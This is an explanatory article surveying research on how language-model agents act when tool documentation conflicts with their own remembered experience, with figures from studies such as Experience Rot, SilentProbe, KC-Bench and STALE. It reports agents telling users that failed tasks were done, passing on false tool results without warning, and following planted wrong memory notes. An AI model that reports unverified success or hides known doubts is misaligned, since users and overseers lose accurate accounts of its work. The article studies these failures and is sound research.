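# How language-model agents choose between documentation and their own experience when the two conflict

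## The two sources and why they come to disagree

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, carries out a task in steps. At each step the model calls a tool, such as a calendar or a database, reads what the tool returns, and chooses its next call. The agent can learn how a tool behaves from documentation, which is text that somebody wrote about the tool before the agent began work, or from experience, which is the agent's own record of what it did with the tool and what happened. The two usually agree, but when they don't, the agent has to act on one of them, and a wrong choice can do damage without producing an error message.

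### Documentation and experience

The shortest piece of documentation is the tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and a schema (a machine-readable list of the values a call may contain). Services can publish these definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. There is often also a longer reference text, which the agent has to search or open. The people who run the agent may add their own rules, such as requiring it to confirm a customer's identity before disclosing an order.

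Many providers leave basic information about their tools out of the documentation, as Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted in *More Vulnerable than You Think*. They measured the effect by deleting parts of the documentation for 212 tasks. For eight of the nine models, deleting the descriptions of a tool's parameters (the values that a call takes) did more harm than deleting the description of its purpose. The largest loss was about seven percentage points. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these losses are a poor guide to current models, but the explanation that Xiong and colleagues suggest does not depend on a model's age. A reader can often guess a tool's purpose from its parameters, but cannot tell from the purpose which values a parameter accepts.

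Experience also comes in several forms, four of which *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares in a study of agents whose tools have changed. Earlier tool calls can stay in the conversation. The agent can write a memory file at the end of a session, which appears among its instructions in the next one. A retrieval program can pick out only the notes that best match the new request. The agent can also save a working script and run it again, which fixes the old way of calling the tool in code. A short note loses the date, the tool's version and the exact reply unless the agent writes them down.

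### A task service with four priorities

The two sources conflict in this example, adapted from a service that Xu and colleagues built. A task service stores a priority from 1 to 4 for each task. The tool definition gives only the range. According to the reference page, "1 is the highest". But the agent's memory file records an earlier session in which the agent sent 4 and the task then showed as "Highest". A user now asks the agent to give a task the highest priority. The service accepts either number and returns the same success message. If the agent picks the wrong one, the user's most urgent task goes to the bottom of the list.

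The API reference for Todoist, a real to-do application, contains both versions of this field (an API is the interface through which other programs reach a service). The entry for adding a task through the sync interface gives 4 as very urgent and 1 as natural, and includes a warning that the application itself displays the most urgent tasks as priority 1. The entries for creating and updating a task through the ordinary web interface give 1 as the highest priority.

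Tools built on Todoist add to the confusion by numbering priorities in opposite directions. Glama, a public directory of MCP servers, lists Todoist servers by two developers, greirson and mehularora8. In greirson's server, 1 is the highest priority for the user, and the conversion code in Glama's *priority-mapper.ts* subtracts the user's number from 5 before the call goes to Todoist. In mehularora8's server, 1 is low and 4 is urgent, according to the tool definition on Glama's *create_task* page. An agent that saved a note about priorities while using one server would get them backwards if it followed that note on the other.

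It is not certain which entry in Todoist's reference is wrong. According to a client library on pkg.go.dev, the package site for the Go programming language, 4 is the highest value in the API and the application shows the reverse. Greirson's code is based on the same assumption. This suggests that the entries giving 1 as the highest are wrong, but the evidence comes from two programmers' assumptions rather than a test of the service.

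### How this differs from other knowledge conflicts

A knowledge conflict arises when two of a model's sources cannot both be right for the case at hand. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) lists three kinds that earlier research had covered. In a context-memory conflict, the text supplied to the model contradicts what the model learned in training. In an inter-context conflict, two pieces of supplied text contradict each other. In an inter-memory conflict, things the model learned in training contradict each other.

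Cheng and colleagues added a fourth kind, the tool-memory conflict, which they define as

f(q) ≠ f(q; T)

where f is the model, q a question and T the set of tools. In other words, the model gives one answer from memory alone and a different one when it uses tools. For GPT-4o, this happened on 14.1% of their test questions. The tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of all questions, the answer from memory on 2.7%, and neither on 4.2%. GPT-4o is now an old model and a newer one would score differently, but the 4.2% illustrates a general point. A conflict proves that at least one source is wrong. It does not prove that the other is right.

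A disagreement between documentation and experience is closest to an inter-context conflict, since both normally reach the model as text. But one of the texts records the agent's own actions, and the agent can often try the tool again, unlike someone comparing two encyclopedia articles. A model with neither a clear document nor a note falls back on whatever convention it learned in training.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, a set of tests for conflicts in agents, describe the agent's sources more formally. They write its next action as

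a_t ~ π(a_t | U, O_<t, K)

Here π is the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each action. U is the dialogue with the user, O_<t is everything the tools have returned before step t, and K is knowledge from training. By their definition, a conflict exists when K and the other evidence support clearly different values for some fact, or when pieces of the evidence contradict each other logically. The formula has no separate term for a manual or a saved note. A note is best understood as an old observation that comes back as text, but the formula does not record its age. Age can determine which evidence the agent should use, as in one group of KC-Bench tasks, where the agent finds an expired and a current contact record for the same person and has to use the current one.

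### Four explanations for the same disagreement

The agent in the priority example has one line of documentation and one line of experience. At least four different histories could have produced them.

The document may be wrong because its writer made a mistake, or because the service reversed its scale and nobody corrected the page. The agent should then follow its note and send 4. Shahmansoori's tests of PRECEPT, a 2026 agent system, are about this situation.

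The agent's experience may be out of date. The note was correct when the agent wrote it, but the service has since reversed its scale and the page describes the new one. Xu and colleagues test this situation, though in some of their experiments the page doesn't explain what the numbers mean. Such changes are normal for a service. According to Todoist's reference, for example, a command for moving a project into a team workspace will in future always run in the background and return a record of the pending operation instead of "ok". MCP servers can even replace their tool definitions mid-session, as Xu and colleagues point out, while notes from earlier sessions stay the same.

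The agent may have misread its own outcome. Suppose the task already had the highest priority, and the service ignored the agent's call because of a misspelled field name. The agent then checked the task, saw "Highest", and concluded that the 4 had set it. In that case, the scale never changed and the note was false from the start. Cheng and colleagues list misinterpreted output and incorrect arguments among the causes of tool-memory conflict.

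Finally, both sources may be right under different conditions. In Todoist, priority 1 in the application corresponds to 4 in the sync interface, so a help page for the application would seem to contradict a note from an agent that called the sync interface. The agent needs to add the missing condition to each statement instead of choosing between them.

A new call with 4, followed by a look at the stored task, would narrow the possibilities:

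| Explanation | What the task shows after a new call with 4 | Number for the highest priority |
|---|---|---|
| The document is wrong | Highest | 4 |
| The experience is out of date | Low | 1 |
| The agent misread its outcome | Low | 1 |
| Both are right under different conditions | Depends on the interface | 4 in one interface, 1 in the other |

This test gives the same result whether the agent's experience is out of date or the agent misread an outcome. The difference doesn't matter for the current task, but it affects which other notes in the memory file should be rechecked. If the tool changed, every note about that tool from before the change is suspect. If the agent misread a reply, its other notes about the tool may be sound, but notes it drew from similar replies should be rechecked.

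### Descriptions and rules

The documentation discussed so far is descriptive, in that it explains how a tool works. A statement such as "1 is the highest" is true or false, and an outcome can be evidence against it. Other documentation is prescriptive and sets out what the agent may or must do. In KC-Bench, the written policy for a retail agent requires a matching email address, name and postal code before the agent discloses personal data or changes an order. If an agent skips the name check and the database returns the order anyway, the agent learns that the database does not enforce the check, but the result is no evidence about whether the agent was allowed to look.

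The two kinds of statement often appear together. Todoist's reference describes one field in its invitation command as reserved for Todoist's own applications, and advises other developers not to rely on it because it may change without notice. A call from an outside program that uses the field might well succeed, but this would not contradict the reference, which does not state that the field will fail for other programs. An agent that treats every successful call as evidence against the documentation will eventually disregard the documentation's rules as well as its errors.

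Some sentences mix instruction and fact. "Send urgent tickets with priority 1" is an instruction, but it rests on the assumption that 1 means urgent. If the scale has reversed, the agent has good reason to doubt the number but no reason to doubt that urgent tickets should come first.

### Why an outcome can mislead

An execution outcome, meaning what the agent observes after an action, comes from the tool itself, so it looks like stronger evidence than a manual. But it can mislead the agent when there is a silent failure, a call that does the wrong thing but returns the same response as a correct call. According to Todoist's reference, if a program tries to reorder a task that the user has deleted, the service drops the command and still returns "ok".

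*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for silent failures in commercial services. One service searches for people by seniority and company size. With the seniority "vp" and the size range "51,200", it found 28,417 people. With "vice_president" in place of "vp", it found none and gave no error. With "vp" and the range written as "51-200", it found 160,884, the same number as with no size range, which shows that the service had discarded the filter. An empty result might make a careful reader suspicious, but the 160,884 records look like a good answer.

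Li and colleagues turned this comparison into a general test. For each parameter, they sent a call without it, a call with a valid value, and calls with altered values that a language model might plausibly produce, such as a synonym or a different separator. They counted a failure as silent if, for instance, the altered call returned no results when the valid call had returned some, or returned the same results as the call without the parameter. They scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors and set aside those that the service still understood correctly.

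The result depended on how the provider had published the constraint. Some constraints are machine-checkable, meaning the schema itself specifies the legal values, format or numeric limits. None of the 111 altered calls against these failed silently. Other constraints appear only in prose descriptions meant for human readers, and 44 of the 61 altered calls against these failed silently.

The zero needs careful interpretation because all the calls went through Monid, a company that resells access to many services and checks each call against the published schema. Monid's checker produced 110 of the 111 errors, and those calls never reached the vendors. The figure therefore shows that a program can catch violations of a machine-readable constraint, but not what the vendors would have done with the same calls. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. The 44 silent failures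 are the vendors' own behaviour, but they come from a sample of cheap, read-only services and cannot be used to estimate a rate for services in general.

For services in general, the study shows only that the conditions for silent failure are common. Among 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions, 15.2% had any machine-checkable constraint, and 40.1% of the descriptions had at least one constraint in prose that was missing from the schema.

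Li and colleagues also gave twelve models ordinary search tasks on such services. One field accepted at least eighteen department names, but its description gave only one as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a name that the service did not recognise. When the researchers listed the names in the schema, the failures fell to 0 of 89. In a further experiment, 94 runs ended with an empty result. The agents tried another value in only 11 of these runs and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94, they told the user that no matching records existed. A memory file written after such a run would contain a false statement based on a genuine tool response.

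Comparing the two sources does not always expose an error of this kind. Another service described its field for a vehicle's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 attempts and received a list of plausible vehicles. If an agent recorded this as a success, its experience would agree with the documentation even though the user had received the wrong cars.

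## What agents do when their experience is out of date

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the published versions of 515 MCP servers and found that by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Many modifications only reworded a description or added an optional parameter, so an agent's notes about the old version would still work. Others changed how the agent has to call the tool, so its experience is out of date.

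In *Experience Rot*, Xu and colleagues tested what agents do when their experience is out of date. They found agents repeating calls that had worked before but that a silent change had since made wrong, a failure they also call "experience rot".

### The design of the experiment

Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. Some changes affect what a call must contain. The calendar's field for participants is "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other, and an event's length is set by either an end time or a duration. The task list's priorities run from "urgent" to "low" or from "p0" to "p3". Other changes keep a number's range but alter its meaning. The highest priority is 1 or 4, day 0 of the week is Monday or Sunday, January is month 1 or month 0, and a duration is in minutes or seconds.

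None of these changes produces an error. If an agent sends "attendees" to the version that expects "guests", the calendar ignores the field and returns its usual acceptance message, as some of the commercial services tested by Li and colleagues would. The agent can discover the changes with a tool that searches the current documentation, or with others that read back the stored data in plain words, such as "Highest" or "Tuesday".

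In each run, the agent first carries out an earlier task itself, such as scheduling an event. The task counts only if the stored result matches the request, and the agent has up to ten attempts. A similar final task then follows in the same conversation. The experiment has three arms:

- With valid experience, both tasks run on the same version of the service.
- With out-of-date experience, the earlier task runs on the other version.
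- With no experience, there is no earlier task.

Every arm uses the same final tasks, and each change runs in both directions. Any difference between agents with valid experience and agents with out-of-date experience must therefore come from the version on which they gained that experience.

Xu and colleagues also varied how complete the documentation was. Complete documentation explains every field and value, while incomplete documentation gives only a range, such as an integer from 1 to 4, and leaves out which end is the highest. When the documentation is incomplete, the user explains the scale in the earlier request but not in the final one, so the agent's experience is the only place where the rule is stated explicitly.

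The researchers tested six models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash. They excluded 136 of the 12,624 runs across all conditions, nearly all because the agent never completed the earlier task. They registered their predictions and analysis in advance for most of the conditions with complete documentation, but not for those with incomplete documentation.

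### Success with and without experience

Out-of-date experience lowered success for every group of changes in this table:

| What changed, and where the current usage appears | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field or value, only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Field or value, also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Meaning of a number, only in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
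| Meaning of a number, in neither | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Agents without experience or a full explanation mostly fell back on a familiar convention, so the 63% in the last row averages cases where that guess was right with cases where it was wrong. They always succeeded when January was month 1 or durations were in minutes, but succeeded only 40% of the time when January was month 0 and 17% of the time when durations were in seconds. A service with conventional numbering would therefore be easier for a newcomer than the average suggests. The convention didn't help agents with out-of-date experience, because they all used the old meaning in their first call.

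These figures also give a rough idea of when experience is worth having. Let p be the probability that the tool has changed since the agent used it. With incomplete documentation, an agent with experience succeeds on average in

100(1 − p) + 23p

percent of tasks. This is more than the newcomer's 63% as long as p is below about 0.48. When complete documentation explains the meaning of the number, the same calculation gives about 0.21, because the newcomer does better. When a field or value changes and the documentation is complete, newcomers already succeed every time, so experience can only lower the success rate. The calculation ignores the time an agent saves by not searching, and it treats all failures as equally bad.

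One change, to the mail client's default recipients for replies, did no harm. Depending on the version, a reply that doesn't specify recipients goes either to the sender alone or to everyone. The agents with out-of-date experience always specified the recipients, so the change never affected them. Xu and colleagues reported this case separately, as they had planned.

### How a failure unfolds

Most failures begin when the agent doesn't search the documentation. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it before their first write in every run, while agents with out-of-date experience did so in 1% of runs. When the meaning of a number had changed, the rates were 70% and 0%. Agents with valid experience rarely searched either, so having done the task before was enough to stop most agents from checking.

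After a tool changed, agents repeated their earlier call in 99% of runs when the tool definition did not show the change, and in 69% when it did. In one calendar run, the definition given to DeepSeek-V4-Flash listed "guests", but the model sent "attendees" and created an event without participants. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash identified a field as missing from the current definition but kept it, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

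Old documentation left in the conversation doesn't explain the copying. Xu and colleagues looked at 144 runs in which a field had a new name or the call had a new structure. In 135 of them, the agent had completed the earlier task without searching the documentation, yet it still repeated the old field in 61% of the final tasks that followed.

After the write, the agent can still catch the mistake by reading the stored state to see what the write did, a step called read-back. Among runs where the tool definition showed the change or complete documentation explained it, 184 used the old call without a read-back, and 183 of those failed. Another 97 used the old call and then read back the result, and 94 of those succeeded, so the agents could usually repair the error once they saw it.

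Finally, the agent tells the user that the task is done. It did so in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation. In another 12 runs with incomplete documentation, it told the user that the write had not taken effect. The counts are approximate because Xu and colleagues identified these reports by searching the final replies for words such as "scheduled" and "updated", but a user would have learned of very few of the failures.

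### Differences between the models

The averages hide a large difference between one model and the others. With incomplete documentation, the results were:

| Model | Success without experience | Success with out-of-date experience | Read-back with out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 85% | 40% | 55% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 43% | 2% | 20% |
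| MiniMax-M3 | 52% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Inkling | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3.8-Flash also began by copying its old call, but it avoided most failures because it read back every write and corrected the errors it found. Without this model, the average success rate with out-of-date experience would be about 9% instead of 23%. The result therefore applies to agents that trust an acceptance message, not to every agent with out-of-date experience.

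But a read-back isn't always enough. Muse-Glimmer-30B read back in a fifth of its runs but succeeded in only 2%. When the documentation leaves out the meaning of a number, an agent that sees the wrong result still has to work out which value to send.

With only six models, this pattern alone can't establish that the read-back causes the recovery. But when Xu and colleagues instructed agents to read back their writes, success also rose for the other five models, which supports that explanation.

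### Memory files, saved scripts and repeated tasks

In the results so far, the earlier task was still in the conversation, but the agent could have done the final task without using it. Agents usually keep a memory because they need something in it, so Xu and colleagues wrote requests that depended on the earlier task. For example, a user might introduce two people as "my review panel" and later ask for a meeting with the panel. Without the earlier task, agents succeeded in 3–10% of these tasks.

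The researchers stored the experience in four ways and used complete documentation throughout:

| Where the agent's experience was | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 100% | 47% |
| A memory file | 99% | 72% |
| Retrieved notes | 96% | 76% |
| A saved script with a note | 91% | 61% |

Here, even out-of-date experience was much better than none, because part of it was still correct. The first write contained the right content, such as the right participants, in at least 95% of runs, though the agents often put the names in the wrong field. An agent that discarded the whole note after a change would also lose the names.

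Notes did less damage than a full conversation, perhaps because agents with notes searched the documentation more often (in 24–34% of runs, against 2% with the conversation). Another possible reason is that some notes left out the old field or value, though 60–73% of the memory files and 92% of the notes that accompanied scripts recorded it. Xu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Agents with out-of-date experience did worse as the number of earlier tasks in the conversation grew. They succeeded in 46% of final tasks after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Agents with valid experience succeeded in 97% to 100% throughout, so the longer conversations did not themselves make the tasks harder. The few agents that still searched the documentation after one earlier task no longer did so after ten.

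### Histories written by researchers

Researchers who study agent memory often write the agent's history themselves instead of having the agent do the earlier task. This is cheaper and gives them more control, but it can change the result. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier task with one they had written, in which an imaginary agent makes a correct call, reads back the stored data and confirms it. With this written history, agents whose experience was out of date succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% when they had done the earlier task themselves.

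The agents had copied the read-back from the written history along with the call. They read back their first write in 84% of runs, compared with 30% after an earlier task they had done themselves. When the researchers removed the read-back from the written history, the rate dropped to 17% and success dropped to 58%. A researcher who writes a careful history may therefore mistake the agents' imitation of that care for an ability to cope well with change.

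### Experience-following

Xu and colleagues did not establish why agents stop checking. They consider their results consistent with experience-following, a tendency that Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) described in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. When a new task closely resembles one in the agent's memory, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. Xiong and colleagues measured both similarities in an agent that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one that predicts a path for a self-driving car, and one that classifies attacks on a network. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model, but the pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

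Whether this tendency helps depends on what is in the memory. The driving agent succeeded in 40.5% of tasks with a fixed memory of 180 examples from the training data. When it added all its own outputs to the memory, success fell to 32.5%. When it added only outputs that were close enough to the correct path, success rose to 50.9%. Xiong and colleagues call the harmful case error propagation, because the agent copies a stored mistake, saves the copy and later copies that too.

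In their experiments, however, the environment did not change. A bad record was already bad when the agent stored it, so a strict enough check at that point could keep it out. Such a check would not have helped in Xu and colleagues' experiment, because the records were correct when the agents gained them and became wrong later. Earlier tasks in that experiment counted as experience only if they succeeded.

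Mistakes can also spread through rules that an agent derives from its records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent turns experience into a rule, acts on it, and then derives new rules from the outcome. An error can persist through this cycle after the original record is gone. If the same happens with out-of-date experience, deleting the old record may not remove what the agent learned from it.

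### Changed tools without old experience

An agent can also do worse after a change for reasons unrelated to its memory. In the main part of *MCPEvol-Bench*, a language model edited the source code of 123 MCP servers over five rounds, adding tools, changing parameters and rewriting descriptions. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions from after rounds three and five. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10.

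GPT-5.4's score fell 13.7%, from 7.23 on the original servers to 6.24 after five rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell 14.4%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. In these three models, planning errors and errors in reasoning about tool outputs each rose by about a third, while invalid calls did not increase significantly.

None of these agents had used the original servers, so out-of-date experience cannot explain the drop. In one example, the new documentation misled the agent. A tool for finding train tickets accepted either a city name or a station code, and its new description mentioned another tool for looking up the codes. The agent looked up two codes and searched only those two stations, although a search by city name would have covered all the stations.

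Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on 50 real historical versions of servers, where GPT-5.4 scored 6.63, compared with 7.56 on the current versions. If both older and newer versions lower the score, the tasks may suit one version better than the others, so the drop on newer versions doesn't prove that newer tools are harder to use.

### When the failure is visible

Silent changes give the agent no reason to doubt its experience. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests what happens when the agent can see that its old choice has stopped working. The test is modelled on a psychological one in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the main version, an agent handles 90 scheduling requests in one session, using three groups of tools that do the same job. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the others return a failure message.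 The working group changes unannounced, and the tool descriptions stay the same.

Some agents did not switch even when failures were visible. When the second change made a previously useless group the only one that worked, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of requests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66%, MiMo-V2.5 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 39%. Without that second change, the rates were between 80% and 100%.

GPT-5.5 did well largely because it called several groups for the same request. This gave it a low score on Ye's measure of set-shifting accuracy,

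Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

where s_k is the share of calls that went to the working group after the k-th change. An agent that always calls two groups, one of which works, gets only 0.5 for each period, although it can complete every request. The low score therefore reflects wasted calls more than failed tasks. When Ye told the agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's average rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models barely improved.

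This instruction would not help against the silent changes in *Experience Rot*, where the old call appears to succeed. An agent that reuses whatever last succeeded would keep making that call.

### Changes in the data

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes a second case in which old memory is worse than none. Agents repeated each task six times in simulated everyday applications. After the third time, the researchers changed the data without telling the agent. For example, an agent might look up who owns a phone number, make a note of it, and send that person money. If the number later belongs to someone else, an agent that relies on its note pays the wrong person.

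Agents that retrieved notes from memory succeeded in 83.4% of tasks before the change and 18.4% after it. Agents without memory succeeded in 68.9% after the change. Ren and Zhang also ran the same tasks in a world where nothing changed, to check that the later tasks were not harder. After adjusting for the small difference in that world, they attributed a loss of 64.8 percentage points to the change. The agents with memory also acted on the wrong target 143 times, while the agents without memory did so once.

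The experience in this test is a fact about someone's data rather than a method of calling a tool. Better documentation would not have corrected it, because a manual does not list who owns each phone number, so the agent had to look the number up again.

### Limits, and evidence from newer models

Xu and colleagues' services are small and synthetic, and each pair of versions differs in only one detail. A real update often changes several things at once, and some of those changes produce errors that would alert the agent. The tasks are short, and all six models ran in the same simple program, without the separate planning or checking steps that some agent systems have. The rule in the incomplete-documentation tests came from the user, so the results may differ for a rule that an agent found by trial and error.

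Some evidence comes from real software. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) built up agents' memories on version 15 of GitLab, a website for managing software projects, then reused them on versions 16 and 18.9. According to Xu and colleagues, the agents that relied on saved workflows lost 11 to 14 points. Some of their memories referred to buttons by identifiers or page positions that no longer matched. This suggests that the problem also occurs outside synthetic services, though losses as large as those in *Experience Rot* may not.

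Xu and colleagues also did not test the strongest current models. *AdaExploreBench* by Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) includes some newer ones, such as GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent has to discover a hidden rule that determines which of four actions is best in each case. It can try out cases of its own before it decides, and the rule changes unannounced partway through. Afterwards, the researchers compare the changes the agent inferred with the real ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64%, GPT-6 Sol 48% and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 10%, where 100% is a perfect match.

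These scores measure whether the agent can describe the rule change, not whether it can adapt to it. GPT-6 Sol chose actions almost as well with the change as without it, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 14.7 points. The agents also received a score for every choice, so a drop could alert them to the change. In *Experience Rot*, a failed call returns the same message as a correct one, so the message gives no such warning.

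Newer models can also follow an out-of-date source in the opposite situation, when the document is old and the evidence is current. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave coding agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol an instruction file that no longer matched the project's code. The agents followed the file in 90% of their choices. But the file was phrased as instructions, and Xu and Wu attribute the result to models giving instructions priority over what a tool returns. An agent's memory of its own calls may not have the same priority, so we cannot use the result to predict how these models would treat out-of-date experience. That would require measuring how often they read back a write that appears to have succeeded.

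## Whether agents notice a conflict and tell the user

An agent facing two conflicting sources needs to be able to notice that they disagree, follow the right source or check, and tell the user about the conflict. It can have one of these abilities without the others. In the priority example, an agent might write in its reasoning that the page and its note disagree, send the number from the note anyway, and tell the user only that the task now has the highest priority.

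Researchers have mostly measured agents' ability to notice and report conflicts in related cases, such as when a tool's output contradicts what the model learned in training, rather than in cases where documentation contradicts the results of execution.

### Noticing without disclosing

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, scored the three abilities separately. They tested five combinations of a model and an agent program, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenHands with GPT-5. In the main tests, they selected research questions to which the model gave a wrong answer from memory and stood by it. The agent then researched the question with tools, where it could find evidence against its belief. Another model read the record of each run and supplied the labels for three scores:

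- Identify measures whether the agent recognised a specific disagreement or missing fact before its final answer. The score falls if the agent overlooks conflicts or reports them on control questions.
- Solve is the share of those cases in which the agent then made a further tool call, repeated none and finished normally. It counts the attempt, even if the answer was wrong.
- Escalate is the share of wrong answers in which the final message named a specific uncertainty.

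On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Claude Code scored 90.0% for Identify, 37.9% for Solve and 0.0% for Escalate. It answered 55.2% of 116 questions correctly and named no specific uncertainty in any of its about 52 wrong answers. On GAIA, another set of research tasks, OpenHands with GPT-5 answered half the questions correctly but scored zero on all three measures.

The scoring rules probably widen the gap between noticing and disclosing. An agent earns Identify credit for naming a missing fact, which can happen in a hard search without any conflict, but earns no Escalate credit for a plain "I don't know". The scores are also rough, because the judging model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 70% of a sample for Identify and 72% for Escalate.

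Sun and colleagues then instructed the agents to name any conflict and report remaining uncertainty. On MoNaCo, whose questions require many documents, GPT-5's Escalate score rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Claude Code's Escalate score on BrowseComp rose only to 3.9%. The instruction can therefore increase disclosure, but not reliably, and sometimes with more wrong answers.

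### Doubting a result and still using it

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines conflicts between a tool's output and the model's own knowledge. The researchers gave 14 models a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code, then altered what these tools returned. For example, a search for the German chancellor might return a former one.

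When a tool's result was changed to a plausible but false one, the agents' final answers contained the false result in 68.0% of search runs, 40.1% of summary runs and 35.5% of calculations. Even on items a model had answered correctly without the tool, the rates were 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, used false search results about half the time.

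Trusting a search over memory is often sensible because facts change, so calculations, whose correct answers are fixed, are a clearer test. When two Qwen3 models gave the user a wrong result from the code tool, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across search and calculation, only 4.2% of answers containing a false result included a warning to the user, or 1.5% without Muse-Glimmer-30B, which gave warnings unusually often.

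Two GPT models mentioned a conflict in at most 14.6% of such runs. But Yang and colleagues could see only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the models may have noticed more conflicts than the summaries show.

Six models used 40.2% of the false calculations when the code tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs, so they could evidently reject most of these numbers. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the source of the number may not explain the whole difference.

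This study partly matches the conflict between documentation and outcomes. A tool's output, which is an execution outcome, conflicts with the model's training rather than with a manual. The output is wrong, as it can be after a silent failure, and the agents trusted it too readily.

### Recognising an outdated memory

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell that something they remember is no longer true. In each of 400 scenarios, a user states a fact and later says something that shows it has changed, without pointing this out. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The researchers placed both statements in a long conversation history and asked three kinds of question: direct questions about whether the old fact still held, questions that assumed it did, and practical requests that depended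 on the current fact.

These are some of the results when both statements concern the same fact:

| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Practical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% |
| CUPMem | 91% | 78% | 32% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the nine models, but averaged only 55.2% across all questions. It could usually recognise an outdated fact when asked, but often went along with a user who took that fact for granted. It did worse when it had to infer the change, for example that a user who cycles to work has stopped after breaking a leg. It scored 69% on direct questions about such cases.

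LightMem and CUPMem are memory programs, both running on the older GPT-4o-mini. LightMem failed mainly at using what it had retrieved. When a question assumed the old fact, it retrieved the new statement 77.5% of the time but still answered wrongly in 99% of those cases. CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built, decides whether older memories still hold as soon as new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though its score on practical requests remained low.

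The old statement resembles out-of-date experience, but both statements come from the user, and the model has no tool to check them. An agent that uses tools could face the same problem if a user asks for "priority 4, the highest" after the scale has reversed.

### Conflicts that appear during a task

In KC-Bench, an agent must notice a conflict while it is working. Lyu and colleagues tested nine models on 238 tasks with a simulated user. To succeed, an agent had to identify the conflict explicitly without exposing or changing protected data, so the score reflects both whether the agent noticed the conflict and how it acted.

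In the retail tasks, the conflict appears only after a tool call returns a customer record with a different name from the one the user gave. Success ranged from 11.8% for gpt-oss-120b to 73.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents overlooked completely different names as readily as similar ones, so they weren't failing because the names were hard to tell apart.

A model that handled one kind of conflict well could fail at another. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 79.7% of the tasks with expired contact records, but in only 7.0% of those where the user stated a falsehood about the world, such as that sushi comes from Korea. Models also sometimes gave in to the user after noticing a conflict. In one task, the user insisted on a phone number marked as no longer in use, and GPT-5.1 and other models accepted it, although some of them had first concluded correctly that it had expired.

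In the retail tasks, the agent first receives a claim and then sees a tool result that contradicts it, the same order of events as when an execution outcome contradicts a manual. But here the claim comes from a user, and the written policy includes instructions for handling a mismatch.

### Following bad advice or the wrong text

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested agents whose memory conflicted with the task and the web page in front of them. They gave five models short memory notes containing plausible but wrong advice, and ran them on 77 tasks from WebArena, a collection of simulated websites. The models' first action followed the advice in 63–72% of cases. They then completed 17–31% of those tasks, compared with 23–49% of the same tasks without a note.

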